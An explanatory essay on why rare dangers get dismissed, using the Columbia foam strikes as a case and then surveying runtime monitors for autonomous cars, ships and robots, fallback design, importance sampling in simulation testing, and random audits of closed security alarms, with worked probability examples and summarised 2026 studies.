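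In October 2002, foam came off the bipod ramp, a part of the tank where large pieces had broken loose before, and damaged a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to fix the problem or prove it safe before the next launch. Managers assigned a study instead, and its deadline slipped past Columbia's planned return.

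### What a safe return proves

At a review before the next launch, managers heard that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. By the rule of three, this record was still consistent with foam destroying the shuttle on up to 2.7% of flights, which would be a very high risk for a crewed vehicle.

The record for large pieces of foam was much shorter. The board later found that the bipod ramp had shed foam on six flights before Columbia's last, and that NASA had missed two of these cases at the time. At the same 95% level, six safe returns are consistent with a risk of up to 39% each time the ramp shed foam.

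The safe returns were still some evidence of safety. Suppose engineers had initially thought it equally likely that these losses were harmless and that each had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle. If the losses were dangerous, the probability of six safe returns would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. Six safe returns would therefore lower the probability that the losses were dangerous from 50% to 35%, which would justify slightly less concern but not dismissing the danger.

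Most of the known damage from earlier strikes was to tiles, but the foam in 2003 hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material. NASA had never tested what foam from the bipod ramp would do there, so the earlier returns provided little evidence about the damage such a strike could cause.

In 1988, the shuttle Atlantis returned safely after debris from a booster knocked off one of its tiles. A thick aluminium plate was underneath, and the mission's commander later told an accident investigation board that the heat might otherwise have burned through. Counting this flight only as a success would hide how close it came to disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, made a similar point about the shuttle's O-rings. He argued that they were not designed to erode, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, even when the shuttle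 landed safely.

NASA also underestimated how often foam came off. Its safety office put the chance of no foam loss from the bipod area at 99%, based on 61 flights. That sample left out three earlier known losses and ignored flights without usable pictures. The board found losses on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10%, including Columbia's last flight.

### How much is hindsight?

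The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agrees, and it rejects Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette because the people approving them didn't believe they were gambling with lives. Every mission had many technical problems, and several trouble-free launches often followed a bad one. Engineers also judged each incident separately, which made a trend harder to see. Histories of the Challenger and Columbia accidents focus on the two accepted problems that led to disaster, but NASA may have been right to accept many others.

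The gradual change in what counted as normal is only part of the explanation. NASA grounded shuttles over faults it considered serious, such as damaged wiring, so its staff were not indifferent to danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA was working towards a fixed date for a major addition to the International Space Station, and that this schedule pressure appears to have influenced the decision to keep flying after the 2002 strike.

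But some criticisms don't depend on knowing the outcome. The ban on debris, the near miss in 1988 and the photo analysts' recommendation all came before Columbia's launch, and managers knew about the strike by the second day of the flight. In 1988, Mission Control had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia had no arm on this flight, but managers could have requested pictures of the shuttle in orbit and declined to. They assumed nothing could be done about serious damage, although the board later described a repair or rescue that might have brought the crew home.

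## Ways to keep rare dangers from being dismissed

NASA's original rule against debris from the shuttle's tank applied no matter how often foam had come off or how many crews had returned safely. Unlike a learned norm, a fixed limit doesn't drift with experience, although people can stop enforcing it. Other remedies are to adjust the norm to the circumstances, make a machine act cautiously before anyone knows the cause of an alarm, or search simulations and old records for dismissed dangers. All of them have drawbacks, usually false alarms, delay or extra work for staff.

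### Measuring the hazard itself

A boiler's pressure gauge can raise an alarm whenever the pressure exceeds what the boiler can withstand, whether this happens every week or has never happened before. A car can make a similar check by comparing the distance to a stationary object in its lane with the distance it needs to stop:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 20 m/s (45 mph), with a delay of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs 10 + 28.6, or about 39 metres, to stop. If a solid object is closer than that, the car should already be braking, whether or not the software can classify the object or has encountered one like it before.

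The check still depends on assumptions about braking. On ice, where braking might reach only 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 143 metres, and a car that always allowed for ice would brake far too early on dry roads. The check also doesn't cover anything that hasn't entered the lane yet. In Tempe, it would have been triggered about 1.5 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was roughly 30 metres away. That would have slowed the car but not stopped it in time.

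Such checks work well when engineers can measure the danger and write a rule for it, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026). Their main limitation is that a hazard nobody has listed has no rule. People can also override a rule, as the Enbridge staff did when they kept pumping past the ten-minute limit. An automatic shutdown would have prevented that, but it would also have stopped the line for harmless gaps that took more than ten minutes to fill.

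Some dangers are hard to measure. An aircraft that finds the runway with a camera may have no second instrument to confirm that the software located the runway correctly. Dario and colleagues tested three indirect checks for this case. They trained a small object detector on synthetic images of landings, then ran it on 2,212 images of 79 runways absent from the training images. By their strict standard, it made an error on 20.2% of the images.

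One check rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the planned approach. Another rejects it if its brightness, saturation or a similar property is extreme compared with the training images. The last rejects it if the detector's internal values are outside the range recorded for correct detections.

| Check | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 23% |
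| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Together, the three checks caught half of the errors, but rejecting the same share of images (40.8%) at random would have caught about 40.8% of them. On their own, the first two checks were barely better than chance, while the check on internal values caught almost twice as many errors as chance would. The three checks together also discarded correct detections amounting to 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider the checks complementary but conclude that they reject too much for safety-critical use.

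The check on image properties caught more errors when the researchers added blur, fog or noise. With slight noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images, including many that the detector had processed correctly. None of the three checks measures a hazard directly, as an altimeter does when it warns that the ground is too close.

### Judging behaviour in context

A ship that leaves its usual route in calm weather may be smuggling or in trouble, while the same detour in a storm may be good seamanship. A monitor can allow for this by learning what is normal for each kind of weather. But it has few past voyages in severe storms to learn from, so it may raise false alarms in those conditions.

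Kim, Jeon and Kim (2026) tried to correct this in *Rarity-Gated Context Conditioning for Offline Imitation Learning-Based Maritime Anomaly Detection*, using ship movements from July to December 2020 in the Bass Strait, between mainland Australia and Tasmania. Their monitor learns how ships normally move and gives a high anomaly score to voyages with unlikely moves. They added the wave height, wind speed and wind direction at each position, and used these values to rescale the network's internal features.

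Their new method also calculates how rare the weather is. If D is the distance of the current waves and wind from their average, in standard deviations and allowing for the correlation between them, the rarity score is

r = 1 − exp(−D²/2)

Weather at a distance of 1 gets a score of 0.39, and weather at a distance of 3 gets 0.99. A gate then decides how far to use the weather-adjusted features instead of the original ones:

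weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (1 + 0.1r) / 1.2))

Here s is the output of a small network that receives the weather and its rarity score. The formula makes the gate only slightly more decisive in rare weather. With s = 1, the weight rises from 0.70 in the most ordinary weather to 0.71 in the rarest. Any larger effect would have to come from how the small network uses the rarity score.

Kim and colleagues trained the monitors on normal voyages and tested them on a mixture with one artificial detour for every ten normal voyages. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

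| How the monitor uses weather | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 12.0% | 78% | 40% |
| As extra inputs | 11.2% | 76% | 40% |
| To rescale features | 9.8% | 80% | 48% |
| To rescale features, with a gate | 10.8% | 85% | 45% |
| The same, with the rarity score | 9.7% | 83% | 47% |

The full method raised about a fifth fewer false alarms than the monitor without weather data. Most of this improvement came from using the weather to rescale features, which brought the false positive rate to 9.8% without a gate or a rarity score. In the rarest fifth of weather conditions, the full method's false positive rate was 9.2%, so storms didn't cause extra false alarms. But all the methods scored lower in rare weather than in common weather on F1, which combines precision and recall.

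The test also used only one simple kind of detour, which shifted part of a voyage two degrees east, about 170 kilometres at that latitude, regardless of the weather. It doesn't measure how well the monitor would catch a smaller detour or one that a smuggler had planned to coincide with a storm. If only one voyage in 1,000 included a detour, the full method's precision would fall from 47% to less than 1%.

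Adjusting for context can also hide real dangers. A ship that behaves as ships usually do in a storm may still be about to sink, so a monitor that allows for weather needs a separate check for danger. Designers also have to choose which circumstances to adjust for. If they adjust for who the captain is, a captain who always takes risks will look normal.

### Acting before the cause is known

A machine can sometimes respond to an alarm before it knows the cause. It can slow down, ask for help or switch to a simpler mode while it gathers more evidence. The expected-loss rule also works with more than two responses.

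Suppose a car on a motorway detects something unclear ahead and has three options with these costs:

| Response | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 |
| Slow down | 30 | 1 |
| Stop in the lane | 5 | 20 |

Stopping when there is no danger can do harm because another car might hit the stopped car from behind. Slowing down has the lowest expected harm when the probability of danger is between 1.4% and 43%, and stopping is best above that. If the car could only continue or stop, it should ignore any danger with a probability below 17%, so the option of slowing down lets it act on much weaker evidence. On a quiet street, where the harm from an unnecessary stop might be only 0.5, the car should stop at any probability above about 0.5%.

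Sometimes stopping is unsafe. Waymo's cars stopped and blocked intersections during the San Francisco blackout, an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes on a staircase. A designer therefore has to choose a safe fallback for each situation and test it. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response to alerts before deployment, including the immediate action and how to correct the underlying problem.

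The fallback also needs a detector that reacts soon enough. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on programs that learn by trial and error to control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander and walking robots, or to play a simple video game. They simulated faults such as noisy sensors and motors that stop responding to commands.

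Their own detector uses one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to work backwards from the next state to the current one. It raises an alarm when the difference between how well the two models fit is unusual for that point in the run. The idea was that some movements are difficult to predict in both directions, so comparing the models should cancel out that difficulty.

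The detector had the highest average AUC of the 15, at 0.958. Removing the backward model changed the AUC by only 0.002, which was not statistically significant, and the simpler version raised its alarm about two steps earlier and had better average precision. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version. Its advantage over other detectors seems to come from taking the machine's actions into account, averaging scores over several steps and adjusting for how scores normally change during a run.

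That last adjustment also matters for testing. Researchers often compare scores after a fault with earlier scores from the same run, but scores can also rise over time when nothing is wrong. When Mittag and colleagues pretended that a fault had occurred in normal runs, 8 of the 15 detectors appeared to detect it. For their main results, they compared each faulty run with a normal run from the same starting conditions, at the same time step.

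The study tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether acting on the alarms would have prevented harm. The full detector took 11 steps on average to raise an alarm, and it raised false alarms on about 5% of normal steps, or about 50 in a normal run of 1,000 steps. A robot that stopped for each one might get little done, but one that only slowed down might still be useful.

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fallback for a four-legged robot that uses a depth camera to see the ground ahead. When the camera image becomes unreliable, the robot ignores it and relies on sensors in its joints and body to walk.

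One controller first trained in simulation with an exact map of the terrain, which was hidden at random so that the controller also learned to walk without it. A second controller then learned to imitate the first using camera images, some of them deliberately corrupted. It estimates its uncertainty about the terrain, and a gate uses that estimate to control whether it relies on the camera. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, which keeps it from switching back and forth.

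The table shows how often the robot crossed each type of terrain in simulation with severely corrupted images.

| Terrain | No fallback training | Fallback training, no gate | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough ground | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Uphill | 0% | 79% | 99% |
| Downhill | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Upstairs | 0% | 73% | 95% |
| Downstairs | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Most of the improvement came from learning to walk without the camera. Detecting the bad images added 4 to 22 percentage points, so a better detector may help little if the machine has no safe fallback.

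The real robot also walked reliably on flat ground and stairs when the researchers covered the camera or shone a torch into it. It had trouble only with strong motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in 60% of trials at 0.5 metres per second and 40% at 1 metre per second. But the researchers ran each condition only five times, and five successes in five trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. The corruption tests also left out gaps and high platforms, because a robot that can't see a gap can't prepare to jump over it. Walking by feel on such terrain would be dangerous, and stopping might be better.

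In the robot-learning system *SEVI* (2026), a recovery program takes over if the proposed action has a high predicted risk or if the risk estimate is too uncertain. The second condition covers actions that the monitor rates as safe only because it wasn't trained on anything similar. The recovery program doesn't learn by trial and error on the physical robot, because practising close to failure could damage it.

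### Asking a language model about the scene

A car shouldn't stop for a stop sign on a billboard, even though it looks like any other stop sign, and it mustn't drive over a fire hose across the road that may look like harmless debris. Language models contain a lot of general knowledge about such situations, so several research groups have asked them to judge whether a scene makes sense. Vision-language models can do this directly from images.

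Speed was an early obstacle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a fast detector compares each scene with a robot's past experience. A slower language model then assesses any anomalies the detector finds, while a planner keeps a safe fallback available. The researchers tested the complete system on a simulated drone.

Later systems apply the approach to other vehicles. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship that starts a fallback manoeuvre when a scene differs too much from past ones, and continues it until a person takes over. In a small test with artificial hazards, the detector caught all of them and had a false positive rate of about 4%. It checks once every one or two seconds, so that false positive rate would mean 72 to 144 false alarms an hour, though many would probably come in clusters.

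In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) compressed a vision-language model and sped up its calculations, which cut the time for one check from about 25 seconds to half a second. A car at 45 mph travels 10 metres in half a second, so this might be fast enough for hazards that develop over several seconds.

Accuracy was a bigger problem. On photographs of road damage, one compressed version had a precision of 83% but a recall of 47%. On video, the same type of compression reduced recall to 10.6%, which a designer who tested only on photographs would not have noticed. The half-second figure for speed comes from a version with a different type of compression.

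Runwal and colleagues also trained an ordinary image detector, which separated damaged roads from undamaged ones almost perfectly. They attribute this to a flaw in the data. The two sets of photographs came from different cameras and places, so the detector could succeed by recognising each picture's source.

A strange scene doesn't necessarily mean a car is doing something wrong. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore asked a vision-language model what the car should do and compared the answer with what it did. The model watched part of a clip, stopping 2.5 seconds before the end so that it wouldn't see the outcome, and chose whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. If the model chose "continue" because a stop sign was only a picture, but the car stopped, the monitor reported an anomaly.

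The researchers tested this on 235 computer-generated clips, 110 of which showed the wrong response. The monitor caught 77% of these, compared with 54% when the same model judged the whole clip in one step. Its false positive rate was also higher, at 12% compared with 7%. An hour of harmless driving contains 720 five-second clips, so a 12% rate would mean about 86 false alarms.

The monitor was much better at catching unnecessary reactions than missed dangers. In a variant where people marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless. It caught only 19 of 40 in which the car failed to react to an unusual hazard, which is the more dangerous mistake. This variant also took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a powerful processor, during which a car at 45 mph would travel almost a kilometre.

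Such a model could still help to review recorded drives, where a 47-second delay hardly matters, or during a drive when there is time to slow down and wait for its result. Like any second detector, it helps most if it makes different mistakes from the car's own software. We can't tell from the clips how often that happens on real roads, because a video generator made them and they covered only 15 groups of scenarios.

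### Making rare events common in tests

Developers can also look for dangers before a system goes into use. In a simulation they can make a rare event happen as often as they like, but the crash rate in the simulation will then be too high. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each simulated event a weight:

weight = probability in reality / probability in the simulation

Suppose the driver ahead of an automated car brakes suddenly in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, and the car crashes in 1 of every 100 of these. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000 encounters. It would take 10 million ordinary encounters to observe 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

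Now suppose that the simulated driver brakes suddenly in half of all encounters. In 20,000 encounters, about 10,000 involve sudden braking and 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so

estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.002 / 20,000 = 1 in 100,000

This gives the correct rate with about the same precision, from 500 times fewer encounters.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to automated cars in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the most informative moments, and removed uneventful moments from the training data, as Liu and Feng had proposed. They also tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

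The speed depends on knowing where the danger is. Suppose the car also crashes in 1 of every 100,000 encounters without sudden braking, perhaps because of a fault in its steering software, and this doubles the true crash rate. The simulation includes only 10,000 encounters without sudden braking, so there is about a 90% chance that it produces no such crash, in which case the developer will report half the true rate. If one occurs, it has a weight of almost 2, about 1,000 times that of the other crashes, and the estimate jumps to about 11 in 100,000.

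Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often events happen in real driving. If drivers brake suddenly twice as often as the developer assumes, the estimated crash rate will be half what it should be.

Weighting can't correct for events that the simulator can't produce. If a simulator can't simulate one car throwing a pedestrian into the path of another, it won't reproduce the Cruise crash however many times it runs. The developer will get a precise estimate of the crash rate for the events in the simulator, and may mistake it for the crash rate on the road.

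Newer video generators can produce a wider range of scenes. Adejumo and colleagues wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them derived from real incidents, and used a generator to turn some of them into video clips for testing. Such clips help find failures that a traffic simulator would miss. But nobody knows how likely each clip is in reality, so the clips can't be used to estimate a crash rate. The scenarios also extend mechanisms that people had already thought of, such as a familiar object in the wrong place, so they could still leave out a danger that works differently.

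### Auditing closed alarms

Once a system is in use, its records contain dangers that people actually dismissed. A security team can look for them by investigating a random sample of the alarms its analysts have closed.

Suppose a team closed 100,000 alarms last year. It checks 300 of them at random and finds no real threats. By the rule of three, up to 3/300, or 1%, of the closed alarms could still be real threats, which is about 1,000 alarms. At 20 minutes per alarm, the audit takes 100 hours and can't rule out a serious problem.

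The result is worse if some missed threats would cost more than others. Suppose 1,000 of the closed alarms concern the company's most important computers. A random sample of 300 will include about three of them, so the audit can't rule out that nearly all 1,000 were real. If each missed threat on these computers costs 100,000, the possible loss is about 100 million.

The team can learn much more from the same 300 checks by concentrating on the severe alarms:

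| Severity | Alarms closed | Cost of each missed threat | Alarms checked | Real threats that may remain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200 | 15 | 1.5 million |
| Medium | 9,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 450 | 450,000 |
| Low | 90,000 | 10 | 40 | 6,750 | 67,500 |

If the team again finds no real threats, the possible loss falls from about 100 million to about 2 million. (Each limit has 95% confidence on its own, so the confidence that all three hold is somewhat lower.) But the team knows less about the total number of missed threats, because 6,750 may remain among the low-severity alarms. This is worthwhile if the severity ratings are right. At Organization A, though, many false alarms ranked above the real ones, and if the ratings are wrong in this way, the dangerous cases may be in the group the team hardly checked. The team should therefore always check some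 low-severity alarms and base severity on what an attacker could damage, not only on the detector's label.

When an audit finds a real threat, the team has to weight it by the number of closed alarms it represents, as in importance sampling. Each high-severity alarm in the sample represents five closed alarms, so two real threats among the 200 sampled suggest about ten among all closed high-severity alarms. Each low-severity alarm in the sample represents 2,250, so a single real threat would produce a large and very uncertain estimate. The team should then check more low-severity alarms before drawing a conclusion.

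Auditors also have to be able to recognise a threat. If they miss half of the real threats, 300 checks provide only as much evidence as 150 perfect ones, and the limit for the simple random audit rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Reading the first analyst's notes is not enough, because they may contain the same mistake. For an alarm like the one about the unknown server at Organization A, the auditor would have to find the server's owner.

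An audit of closed alarms can't find threats that never raised an alarm. The team could also check random events that raised no alarm, but on Axelsson's site, where only 2 in 100,000 events are intrusions, it would have to check at least 50,000 on average to find one. It would be a better use of time to simulate attacks, as CISA did, and count how many raise an alarm and how many of those alarms the analysts close.
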